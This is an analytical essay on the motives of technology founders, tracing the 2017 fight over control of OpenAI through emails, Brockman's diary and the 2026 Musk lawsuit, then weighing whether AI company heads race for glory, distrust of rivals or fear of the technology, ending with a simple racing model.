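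Gelman writes that technology founders like to describe a young company as a clever little mammal that outlives the dinosaurs. Once their own company is huge, the same story implies that a newcomer will defeat it. Their company is also supposed to grow by 20% a year forever. He thinks these pressures make founders so insecure that they try to change the rules, for example by making themselves useful to governments. In his view, the heads of large American companies in the mid-twentieth century also lobbied, but they thought they deserved their positions and had no reason to expect to lose them.

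Gelman's readers raised good objections. One pointed out that Bill Gates and Steve Ballmer became enormously rich at Microsoft and then left. Another thought economics was a better explanation than ideology. Serving one more user costs a digital company almost nothing, and a social network becomes more useful as more people join, so one company tends to take most of the market. In that case founders would be right to fear a rival, whatever stories they told. Andrew Grove, who ran Intel but is not usually counted among its founders, called his 1996 book *Only the Paranoid Survive*.

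If economics is the main reason, hired executives in these markets should be as anxious as founders. If Gelman is right about the story, founders should be more anxious, because having once been the newcomer is central to how they see themselves.

### Beliefs about the end of history

Some founders also see themselves as working at the decisive moment in history. Liz Bucar, who studies religion at Northeastern University, argues that technology leaders' beliefs about the ultimate future are shaping how companies develop AI behind closed doors (*Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You*, TIME, 2026, extract on Northeastern's website). She calls such beliefs an eschatology, from the Greek for "last things". She explains that people don't need to be religious to have one, and that what they expect to happen determines what they feel obliged to do now.

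Three executives might react differently to a rule that would delay their new AI system by a year. The first thinks the system is a useful product, so the delay would cost the company some money. The second thinks it will soon lead to cures for nearly every disease. About 60 million people die every year, so he may regard the delay as a catastrophe and feel justified in fighting the rule by almost any means. The third has an equally dramatic view of the future, but thinks the system might kill everyone, and could want a much longer delay. To predict what founders will do, we need to know what outcome they expect and whether they think they can change it.

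These beliefs also make the founder's job look more important. Someone who expects the next ten years to determine the course of history will probably think that whoever leads that change will matter more than any ordinary president or inventor.

It is hard to tell belief from salesmanship here. In *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, Kahn (2026) first took Musk's prediction that money won't matter in 2036 as an economic forecast, then decided it was a religious vision of an ideal future. But he also quotes Thiel calling Musk "a grandmaster of sales". According to Schwarz, the stories of doom and rebirth that some of the technology elite tell are a source of power.

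Some people in the industry seem sincere. Gilman (2026) reports in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* that Jacob Coxon, who had trained AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought the industry was gambling with people's lives. Giving up such a job is stronger evidence of sincerity than a speech to investors.

Comparing these beliefs to religion is more useful as a warning than as evidence against them, because people who feel sure how the future will turn out may excuse things they would otherwise consider wrong. Neither the comparison nor doubts about founders' motives show that the beliefs are false.

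### What grand missions make possible

The case for grand missions is that they attract people and money to work that would otherwise not happen. Suppose an engineer could earn $500,000 a year at an advertising company but accepts $300,000 to work on a treatment for a disease. The mission is worth at least $200,000 a year to her. A company with 100 such engineers saves $20 million a year, which may let it survive several failures.

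Some projects need this patience. SpaceX's first three rocket launches failed before the fourth reached orbit in 2008, and an owner who only wanted a good return might have stopped. Few scientists took AGI seriously when Hassabis and his co-founders started DeepMind in 2010, but Thiel's venture fund was one of their first investors. Employees who took a lower salary to work for a cause also have reason to object if the founder abandons it.

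This defence is fairly strong for projects that nobody else would have funded, but founders may exaggerate how many of their projects fit that description. Brockmann and colleagues note that the technology elite made their fortunes from technologies that Americans had developed over decades with a lot of public money. An inspiring mission also helps a founder whether or not the project is good, and Theranos used one to recruit.

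### Would other founders do the same?

If investors and competition reward these ambitions, replacing the current founders might change very little. Disconnect's *Better founders won't fix Silicon Valley* makes this argument, though it is very critical of the people in charge. Its main example is Google, whose founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, wrote as doctoral students that advertising would compromise a search engine. They later introduced advertising with limits, and as the company grew it came under pressure to remove them. Disconnect argues that different executives would have done the same.

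Google's history fits this claim but can't prove it, because the same two founders were there throughout. It shows that people with good intentions can give way, or change their minds, when a lot of money is at stake. We would need to see other founders in the same position to know whether they would have held out.

AI companies also face competitive pressure. According to Gilman, Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks said that the people closest to the technology are the most alarmed but keep building it because of competition. A new chief executive would face the same rivals.

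Disconnect mentions Wikipedia and the messaging service Signal as exceptions. Both are nonprofits, which suggests that a company's structure matters more than its founder's character. A reader of the article points out that Jimmy Wales co-founded both Wikipedia and Fandom, a commercial site for fans, and thinks Wikipedia has stayed excellent while Fandom has become terrible. If that is right, the same founder got very different results from different structures. But founders usually choose the structure before investors have much say, so replacing a founder at the start could change much more than replacing one 20 years later.

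The argument is also weakest for the most powerful founders. A chief executive whom investors can dismiss may have to give them the growth they want, but a founder who controls most of the votes can refuse. That founder's own wishes therefore matter more, and blaming the system is a weaker excuse.

A board that replaced a founder would probably choose from the same group of people whom investors have already selected for their grand plans, so the replacement would likely be about as ambitious. But ambitious people can differ greatly in how honest they are and how much danger they will accept on other people's behalf.

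## What did OpenAI's founders say about one another's motives?

In 2017 four of OpenAI's founders tried to turn their nonprofit laboratory into a company and fell out over who would control it. Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made many of their emails public. In those emails, the founders told one another they didn't trust each other's reasons for wanting to be in charge.

The four were Musk, who had given most of the money; Altman, who then ran Y Combinator; and Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who ran the laboratory. Shivon Zilis acted as a go-between for Musk and the others.

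### Why they wanted a company

Altman proposed the project to Musk in May 2015. He thought nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", according to the court document in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. A month later he suggested that a nonprofit own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, he proposed that five people decide: himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires.

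Musk also worried about Google, and has said he backed OpenAI because he thought its co-founder Larry Page didn't take the dangers of AI seriously enough. But he had doubts about the nonprofit from the beginning. In November 2015 he told Altman it would probably be better to have a standard company "with a parallel nonprofit". OpenAI (2024) published this email and many of the later ones in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

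By 2017 the founders' main problem was the cost of computers. On 12 July Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that OpenAI needed to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible. Over the next year, the equipment would cost up to $12 million and running it another $5–6 million. Spending would then have to grow exponentially, though he thought the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion. With enough money, he wrote, they had "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

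Donations on that scale seemed unlikely. The next day Brockman told Zilis that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be any more. Brockman said he and Sutskever agreed. A week later Musk forwarded an article about China's AI plans as another possible reason to change course. Brockman answered that OpenAI should become a for-profit company in 2018 and, at some point, a government project. When OpenAI's software beat top human players in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2 on 11 August, Musk called the win "the triggering event" for the next step.

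Musk, Brockman and Sutskever had therefore all accepted the idea of a for-profit company before the real argument began.

### What Musk asked for

In late August Zilis sent Musk a summary of Brockman and Sutskever's worries. They would accept Musk having nearly full control at first if he gave the company enough of his time. Their one fixed condition was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI, with power spread more widely after two or three years. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and that Zilis should encourage them to start their own company.

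The talks went on anyway. By OpenAI's account, Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own most of the shares. OpenAI says Zilis told Brockman in a message on 4 September that Musk had sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50% and 60%.

On 13 September Musk proposed a board on which he would appoint four directors and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold the other three seats. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board would grow to 12 members, or probably 16 if it "really ends up deciding the fate of the world". On a board of 16, his four seats would give him 25% of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. He added that if everyone else they invited to join was against the founders, "we should probably lose".

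Another rule in the same email greatly weakened this apparent promise to give up control. A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. With seven directors, any two could block a newcomer, so Musk's four appointees could have kept their majority for as long as they voted together.

Musk may not have intended this. He wrote that he was "super tired" and that, in his experience, a board of sensible people almost never came down to a single vote. But under these rules, the others would have had to rely on his goodwill to end his control.

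OpenAI's posts also allege that Musk said in conversation that he didn't care about the shares for himself but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars, and that he needed full control because he had been burned before by not having it. If this account is right, Musk resembled Lew Cirne, who insisted on controlling his second company after losing his first. Lammers and colleagues would call that a wish for autonomy.

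On 15 September Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the new venture. This is a for-profit company that also commits to a public purpose. The founders often called it a "B-corp".

### "Honest Thoughts"

Five days later Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", which he and Brockman had both signed. They wrote that if the project succeeded, these would be the most important talks the world had ever seen. They said they had realised the day before, while considering their final commitment, that they were making a mistake by hiding serious concerns. They had been afraid of damaging the relationship or losing Musk and Altman as partners.

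They first told Musk that they wanted to work with him so badly that they would give up shares and personal control, and make themselves "easily firable". But they said they had been careless about what his control could mean for the world, because it had seemed arrogant to take the possibility of success seriously. They said the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he didn't want this, but they thought he had negotiated as if absolute control was extremely important to him.

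As an example, they pointed out that Musk had said he hated being chief executive and would much rather not do it, but also that he needed the title so that everyone would know he was in charge. They feared that as the company came closer to AGI, he would decide to keep his control, whatever he intended at the time.

Musk had apparently reassured them that they could always leave. They answered that the company would matter far more than any individual once it was on track to build AGI, so their leaving would be no threat. They also shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", and thought it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to, when they could design one that avoided the possibility.

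They had two smaller worries. They expected any purchase of Cerebras, a chip start-up, to go through Musk's car company, Tesla, which had a duty to its own shareholders. They also thought OpenAI had worked well because Altman acted as a counterweight to Musk. They had been ready to ignore the question of long-term control in these talks, "while Sam stood his ground".

They praised Altman's judgement, but told him they hadn't been able to trust it fully during the negotiation because they didn't understand his "cost function", an engineer's term for what someone is trying to minimise or avoid. They said they didn't understand why being chief executive mattered so much to him, and that his stated reasons had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also asked how AGI connected to his political goals, and how his thinking had changed.

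Finally, they criticised themselves for letting the prospect of making money within two or three years influence their decisions. They said they hadn't pressed the issue of control because they thought their shares were good enough, "so why worry?" They compared this attitude to that of AI experts who ignore safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI. They ended by asking that all four meet that day.

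In Wasserman's terms, Brockman and Sutskever had been about to choose being rich over being king, and then noticed how much Musk might end up controlling. Their email is unusually good evidence because sending it risked the project's main source of money and meant admitting something unflattering. But they also stood to gain, since less control for Musk would have left more for everybody else, including them.

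### The replies

Musk replied nine minutes later. "Guys, I've had enough," he wrote. "This is the final straw." He told them they could either do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he said, he was "just being a fool" by giving them free money to create a start-up. Within the hour he added that the earlier offer no longer stood.

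He didn't respond to the warning about a dictatorship, but his complaint had some merit. He had paid for most of the laboratory, and the two people who ran it had just told him they had been hiding their real views.

Altman replied the next morning with one line that didn't answer the questions about his motives: "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" On 22 September Zilis told Musk that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, found their messages inconsistent and at times childish, and wanted ten days away to work out how far he could trust them. Altman may have explained to them in person why he wanted the title, but the published emails from these weeks contain only the two sides' doubts about each other.

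Over the following months Musk argued that OpenAI should join Tesla, which could pay for the research. On 31 January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He was also concerned about his reputation. He said that unless things changed he would publicly distance himself from OpenAI, because he would not accept a situation where "the perception of my influence and time doesn't match the reality".

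Brockman replied that day that OpenAI should expand but try its best to remain a nonprofit. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. Musk left the board in February.

In 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company, controlled by the nonprofit, that limited how much investors could earn. Musk saw the announcement in advance and afterwards asked OpenAI to make clear that he had no financial interest in the company. OpenAI says it offered him shares several times and that he declined. His refusal makes it harder to believe that he mainly wanted money, since the shares would later have been worth a fortune. In 2022, when he read that investors valued OpenAI at about $20 billion, he told Altman it was "a bait and switch".

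### Brockman's private notes

Brockman also kept a private journal, which Musk's lawyers obtained for the lawsuit and used to argue that Brockman and Altman had deceived Musk. In one entry Brockman wrote, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon." He wondered whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick, and then asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

Fortune dates this entry to September 2017, and TechCentral's *Greg Brockman’s diary takes centre stage in Musk vs OpenAI* (2026) also dates it to 2017. Sherwood News dates it to August 2018, but Musk had already left the board by then, so there would have been no need to escape his control.

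Brockman testified that he had been at "a fork in the road", deciding whether to let Musk take over or raise money without him. *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that he described the notes as an attempt to find out what would make him satisfied with his working life. His stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion by the time of the trial. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked why Brockman hadn't given most of it to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

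Someone can want a billion dollars and still care about the mission. But Brockman had already admitted in "Honest Thoughts" that money was affecting his decisions, so we don't need Molo's reading of the journal to believe it mattered to him.

Other entries are about honesty. On 6 November 2017 Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp". He didn't want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He wrote about Musk that "the true answer is that we want him out". If they created a for-profit company without Musk, he wrote, Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". He thought that taking the nonprofit from Musk and converting it without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

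Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted some of these lines in January 2026 when she refused to dismiss the case before trial. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that follows AI lawsuits, quotes her as saying the notes "could be read to suggest" that Brockman meant to deceive Musk. At that stage she only had to decide whether a jury could reasonably read them that way. The notes mattered so much legally because, according to Fortune, donors who dislike what a charity later does can usually do nothing except stop giving, unless somebody lied to them when they gave.

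OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) published longer extracts and argued for a kinder reading. It says Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats and promising not to leave for some time, and that they refused because they might not be able to keep the commitment. On this reading, Brockman wrote about a lie because he was trying to avoid telling one. OpenAI also says Musk and his staff knew that Brockman and Sutskever preferred a for-profit company. Brockman testified that the remark about stealing the nonprofit concerned whether to remove Musk from the board, which they never did.

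This explanation fits the line about not wanting to promise anything, but not so well the line about Musk's story being correct. On 22 September Zilis had told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the nonprofit. Six weeks later Brockman wrote that they truly wanted something else. They might have changed their minds, or they might have told Musk what he needed to hear.

The same extracts show that Brockman also wanted to outdo Musk, a motive that neither side's lawyers had much reason to discuss. After a meeting with Musk about fundraising, Brockman wrote that if they succeeded, they would have shown Musk that they could "outperform him even at something he's great at". This is close to Schumpeter's will to conquer. Brockman also worried in his notes about whether he was behaving morally.

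### What the trial added

Musk sued in 2024, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. He said Altman and Brockman "stole a charity" (OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026)) and described himself as a donor they had duped. He wanted the court to remove Altman from the board and make OpenAI pay damages to its own charitable arm, not to him. OpenAI's side replied that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever, and that Musk was suing because he couldn't control it, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

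Altman told the jury that Musk had raised the idea of passing control to his children. OpenAI had made a similar claim in January, writing that Musk "surprised us by talking about his children controlling AGI" in a discussion of who would succeed him. If Musk said this and meant it, it would undermine his promise that he would have control only at first. But OpenAI cited no note or email from 2017 to support the claim in its January post. Musk might also have made the remark only in passing, and his email of 13 September described a board on which he would soon be in the minority.

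Brockman similarly testified that Musk had stormed out of a meeting in 2017 after the others refused him absolute control (TechCentral.ie's *Musk ‘was going to hit me,’ OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026)). He also told jurors that Musk had rejected proposals to limit his authority (Daily Journal's *OpenAI co-founder testifies Musk demanded control, walked away when denied* (2026)). Musk was much friendlier in his email of 13 September, where he wrote that he was impressed by the quality of their discussions about shares and the board, and had "a really good feeling about this".

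On 18 May, after about two hours, the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued after the statute of limitations had expired. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports that the jurors answered only questions about timing and did not rule on the accusations. The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to Judge Gonzalez Rogers. She accepted its finding and dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*). She said there was a "substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding.

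The verdict therefore didn't establish anyone's motives, because a donor whom a charity cheated can sue too late, and so can a donor who knew about the plan all along and regrets walking away. During the trial the judge had said the case would come down to "who the jurors are going to believe" (Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026)), but the jurors didn't have to say whom they believed.

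Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the ruling would create a precedent for looting charities (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). As of early December 2026, news outlets had not reported a ruling on such an appeal. In a separate case, Musk's company xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit in July after its trade-secrets lawsuit against OpenAI was dismissed (MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

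### Who chose the evidence

The emails are better evidence than the testimony. In 2017 the four men still hoped to work together, and none of them knew that a jury would hear their words. By 2026 they were remembering conversations almost nine years old, and each had a great deal at stake. Altman could have lost his board seat and Brockman much of his fortune. Musk owned a competitor that would have gained from a weaker OpenAI, even if he received no damages.

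By then they also disliked one another. OpenAI's lawyers told the court that Brockman had suggested both sides drop their claims, and that Musk replied in a text two days before the trial that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America" (Newsday). The judge did not admit the exchange as evidence. OpenAI runs a web page that attributes Musk's lawsuits to jealousy and regret.

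But both sides chose which parts of the 2017 record to emphasise. When OpenAI published "Honest Thoughts" in 2024, it reprinted the whole email, including the questions to Altman, but its summary quoted only the passages about Musk. OpenAI left out Zilis's report that Altman found Brockman and Sutskever childish, which became public through the lawsuit. Musk's lawyers quoted him as insisting in September 2017 that OpenAI remain essentially a "philanthropic endeavor", but according to OpenAI's longer version of the notes, he was asking how to move from a nonprofit to something philanthropic that was also "B-corp or C-corp or something".

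The court's copy of the email thread dates Altman's one-line reply to the morning of 21 September. OpenAI's reprint gives it the same timestamp as Musk's first angry message on the 20th, so Altman seems to reply immediately, when in fact he had a night to think about Musk's ultimatum. This looks more like a copying error than a deception, but it is a good reason to prefer the court's copies.

Statements that hurt the person who made them deserve the most weight. Brockman and Sutskever had little to gain from admitting that money had distracted them, and Brockman was writing only for himself when he said Musk would have a point. Musk's remark that he would "unequivocally" have control at first is also reliable, because he wrote it himself. His alleged remarks about Mars and his children are less certain, because his opponents reported them after the quarrel had begun.

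### Everyone feared a dictator

In the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders argued about who would control the company. Their disagreement about profit mostly came later. They all described the danger in much the same way. Altman and Musk had started OpenAI so that Google would not get to AGI first. Musk feared what Hassabis might do with it, and Brockman and Sutskever feared what Musk might do. In 2026 Musk asked a court to remove Altman, while OpenAI said it had refused Musk's terms to prevent one man from controlling AGI.

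These fears may all have been sincere, but a founder who fears a rival can also use that fear to justify taking control. Musk could have seen his majority as protection against Google, and Altman could have seen his own wish to be chief executive the same way.

It is more informative to look at which limits each founder would accept on his own power. Brockman and Sutskever offered to make themselves easy to dismiss, although they never had to go through with it. Musk offered to end up with a quarter of the votes, under rules that let his appointees decide when that would happen. Altman proposed in 2015 that five people, including himself, share the final decision, but two years later his partners couldn't work out why he wanted to be chief executive. He got the job in 2019. Sutskever was among the directors who dismissed him in 2023, but Altman was chief executive again within days.

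## Do the heads of AI companies race for glory or out of distrust of their rivals?

The people who quarrelled over OpenAI in 2017 now compete through separate companies. Altman and Brockman lead OpenAI, Musk has his own AI business, and Amodei, who worked at OpenAI during the quarrel, heads Anthropic. Altman, Musk and Amodei have all warned that AI could do catastrophic harm, yet all three keep building more powerful versions of it.

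The heads of AI companies may each fear that someone worse will build advanced AI first. They may be sincerely worried about safety and think they can help. They may want glory or power and talk about humanity because it sounds better. Or they may have persuaded themselves that what suits them also suits everyone else.

### What they say they want

Amodei started out as a biologist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease only a few years before a cure arrived, and that he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would speed up medical research. According to VandeHei's summary of Roose's book, his hero is Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction and urged his colleagues to keep it secret. Szilard later feared that Germany would build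 a bomb first, so he drafted the letter from Einstein that led to the American atomic bomb project. He then fought to restrain the bomb's use. Amodei has likened himself to Szilard, and used to give every new employee a copy of *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. The comparison is not reassuring, because Szilard helped start the project but could not control what the government did with the result.

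In April 2026, after someone threw an incendiary device at his house, Altman wrote a blog post that tried to explain why AI companies quarrel so much. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* quotes him as saying that AGI "makes people do crazy things". He was comparing the situation to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner power over others and corrupts most people who touch it. Altman said the ring was the "totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'", not AGI itself. His remedy was to share the technology widely, and he said OpenAI wanted a voice but not all the power. Some of the wisest characters in Tolkien's story refuse the ring altogether because they know they would try to do good with it, whereas Altman wants to keep part of the power. PC Gamer asks why an unelected executive should have a part.

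DeepMind's founders used to describe their mission as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. According to VandeHei's summary of Roose's account, Hassabis expected scientists and world leaders to oversee AI in a laboratory, and the public to see it only once it had solved some big problems. He also doubted that making AI larger would be enough to keep improving it. Altman and Amodei bet that it would, which gave them their early lead. VandeHei therefore sees Hassabis as a scientist forced into "a race he didn't want". The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had rejected DeepMind's long campaign for more independence, which partly supports this view, though Hassabis could dislike the race and still badly want to win it.

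When Musk launched xAI in 2023, he said its purpose was to understand the true nature of the universe. He has also said that he competes so that no single company dominates. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, gives a less generous account in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026). He writes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* alarmed Musk, who then tried to build AGI himself and "control as much of it as he could". Musk registered xAI in March 2023 and later that month signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. He might have done both because he thought he would be the safest builder, or because he needed time to catch up.

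Zuckerberg usually talks about giving everyone their own superintelligence, but *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) gives a more personal reason for building AI. He wrote that building Meta's services within the limits Apple set for apps on its phones had been a formative experience, and that he did not want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. This sounds like the wish for autonomy that Lammers and colleagues found in their experiments. Asked on a podcast in September 2025 about Meta's AI spending, he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that moving too slowly was the bigger risk.

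Masayoshi Son founded SoftBank, the Japanese investment company that later became one of OpenAI's largest backers. In June 2024 he told shareholders, "I think I was born to realize ASI", meaning artificial superintelligence, which he expects to be 10,000 times smarter than any person. According to Daniel (2024), in *SoftBank’s billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth*, Son described his earlier investments, including Uber and Alibaba, as a warm-up. He also said that during a dark period two years earlier, he had cried at the thought that the rest of his life was limited and he hadn't "done anything yet". Son was already one of Japan's richest men, so he evidently didn't count wealth as an achievement, which makes his remarks unusually clear evidence of a legacy motive. They were also a sales pitch, because he was speaking to people whose money he wanted to invest in AI.

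### The fear that someone worse will win

The economist Tyler Cowen read an advance copy of Roose's book and thought its main theme was how fiercely Amodei, Altman and Musk compete. In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, Cowen (2026) writes that none of the three would trust the other two with extremely powerful AI, so each sincerely believes the world would be best off if his own company won.

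On this view, we should believe these men when they say they want to help humanity, even though their way of helping requires them to win. Cowen does call them selfish in the sense that they want power, by which he means the ability to get things done, not necessarily to coerce people. But they think their having power is closely connected to the world doing well, and they worry even more about losing than about safety.

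Cowen recommends watching what the companies spend on compute, the chips and data centres that AI runs on. In September 2026 this spending was still growing quickly while the companies' leaders talked about slowing down, which is a good reason to doubt that they care only about safety. But a company with more customers also needs more chips to serve them, so a leader who only wanted profit would buy more chips too. The spending is evidence that the companies intend to compete, but it doesn't reveal their motives.

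The 2017 emails fit Cowen's account well, since everyone in them feared somebody else's dictatorship. Amodei, Altman and Musk could each be right to distrust the other two, but at most one of them can be right that his own company would be the best winner.

This doesn't trouble Cowen much, because he would like the leading companies to roughly tie for first place and keep competing. He sees the race as ordinary competition with unusually high stakes. But Altman told his staff about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely, and in one of them a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips its rivals need, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. If the winner could do that, competition would end, and even a founder with no interest in ruling anyone would have a strong reason not to come second.

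### The fear of the technology itself

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) offers good evidence against some critics' claim that AI executives only pretend to be afraid of AI, because frightening products sound powerful or strict rules would shut out smaller competitors.

First, people with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. Two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, now campaign about the danger, and Hinton left Google before he started. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried, the opposite of what the critics' theory predicts.

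Second, some of the executives were worried about AI long before they had companies. Amodei took part in a long written debate about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when he didn't work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said in a podcast that he hoped the growing number of organisations working on AI could be made to cooperate on safety. He also hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who suggested that the leading laboratories form a coalition and eventually work with an international body. Hedley later told the *New Yorker* that Brockman kept asking, "How do we win?" Hedley was recalling meetings from almost a decade earlier, and Brockman may remember them differently.

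Alexander's evidence shows that Amodei didn't invent his fears to sell Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but not that fear is his only motive. A person may sincerely dread a technology and also want to be the one who brings it under control. The evidence also doesn't explain why someone so afraid of an arms race would join one by starting another company.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives an explanation he calls the "Race to the Top". He says this means making good behaviour an advantage, so that rivals have to copy it. It doesn't mean building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says that after a few have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

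Amodei admits that this works best if Anthropic is in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore drawing other companies into two races at once, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. If even the best practices are far too weak, as Mowshowitz thinks, the improvement in safety doesn't justify speeding up the race to superintelligence. Applicants may also exaggerate how much they care about safety so that Anthropic will hire them.

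Amodei's theory gives a person who fears AI a reason to build it, which an ambitious person would want to do anyway.

### Altruism as a cover for ambition

Harsher critics find this coincidence too convenient. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, argues that AI companies say they respect democracy while deploying extremely dangerous technology without the public's consent. A founder who believed in sharing power would presumably first ask people whether they wanted the technology.

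That is a serious objection to the companies' conduct, but weak evidence of their heads' motives, because someone who sincerely thought a worse rival was about to win would also go ahead without waiting for permission. The objection is just as strong if the founder means well, since the public has not consented in either case.

Goertzel agrees with much of what Amodei says about risk, but finds sincere worry "thoroughly tangled up with crass self-interest" and with elitism. He thinks everybody has both selfish and cooperative drives, and that fierce competition for limited resources tends to push people towards grandiosity, which he says has happened to him more than once. Goertzel has spent decades on his own approach to AGI, so he isn't a neutral judge of better-funded rivals.

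The best evidence for ambition comes from cases where a founder's stated purpose conflicted with his own advantage. For example, OpenAI's 2026 principles omitted its earlier promise to help a safety-conscious rival. Such cases are rare because the same choice usually serves both the founder's purpose and his advantage.

### Persuading oneself first

A founder might also be sincere and mistaken about himself. In *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception* (2011), the psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers argued that people deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. Liars have to keep track of the truth while telling a different story, and the effort and nervousness can give them away. Someone who believes the story avoids both. If the story turns out to be false, other people will probably be more forgiving, because they punish honest mistakes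 less than lies.

Von Hippel and Trivers thought that people deceive themselves mainly by treating welcome and unwelcome information differently. A founder who benefits from believing that his company is the most responsible one might read every report about a rival's accident but only skim those about his own. He might look hard for flaws in an unwelcome safety test and accept a welcome one at once. After a few years, he would have a very one-sided collection of facts without ever having to lie to himself.

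One objection to the theory is that people are bad at spotting lies. In laboratory studies they are right only about 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, so liars would seem to have little need to fool themselves. Von Hippel and Trivers replied that most of these studies use trivial lies told to strangers who can't ask questions. Colleagues who have known each other for years may do much better.

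There is stronger evidence that arguing for a position makes people believe it. Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele (2022) studied international debating competitions, where organisers randomly assign each team a side. Debaters came to think that the facts favoured their side and became more confident in it, even when they could earn money for accurate answers. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but the debaters had argued very briefly for a position they didn't choose, whereas a chief executive argues for his own company for years and gets rich if people agree.

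This helps to explain how Amodei, Altman and Musk could each sincerely believe that he is the right person to win. It also suggests treating some of a founder's beliefs with more suspicion than others. Amodei feared AI before he had any financial stake in it, so self-interest doesn't explain that fear well. His belief that the world is safer with Anthropic near the front deserves more suspicion because he has only held it while running Anthropic, though it may still be true.

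### Why racing looks the same whatever the motive

A simple model from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, makes it easier to see why these explanations are so hard to tell apart. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses how careful to be, and being careful slows it down. The first team to finish wins, but the less careful it was, the more likely a disaster that hurts everyone.

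The model uses a number called enmity (e) to measure how much a team minds a rival's success. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two companies are evenly matched and both take every precaution. Each has a 50% chance of winning, and nothing goes wrong. The value of this race to the head of one company is:

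0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − e) = 1 − 0.5e

Now suppose he cuts some precautions, so that his system would be safe only 90% of the time, but his chance of winning rises to 70%. The rival stays fully safe. The race is now worth:

0.7 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.3 × (1 − e) = 0.93 − 0.3e

The second figure is larger when 0.2e is more than 0.07, that is, when e is above 0.35. Above that level, he does better by his own standards if he accepts a 7% chance of disaster.

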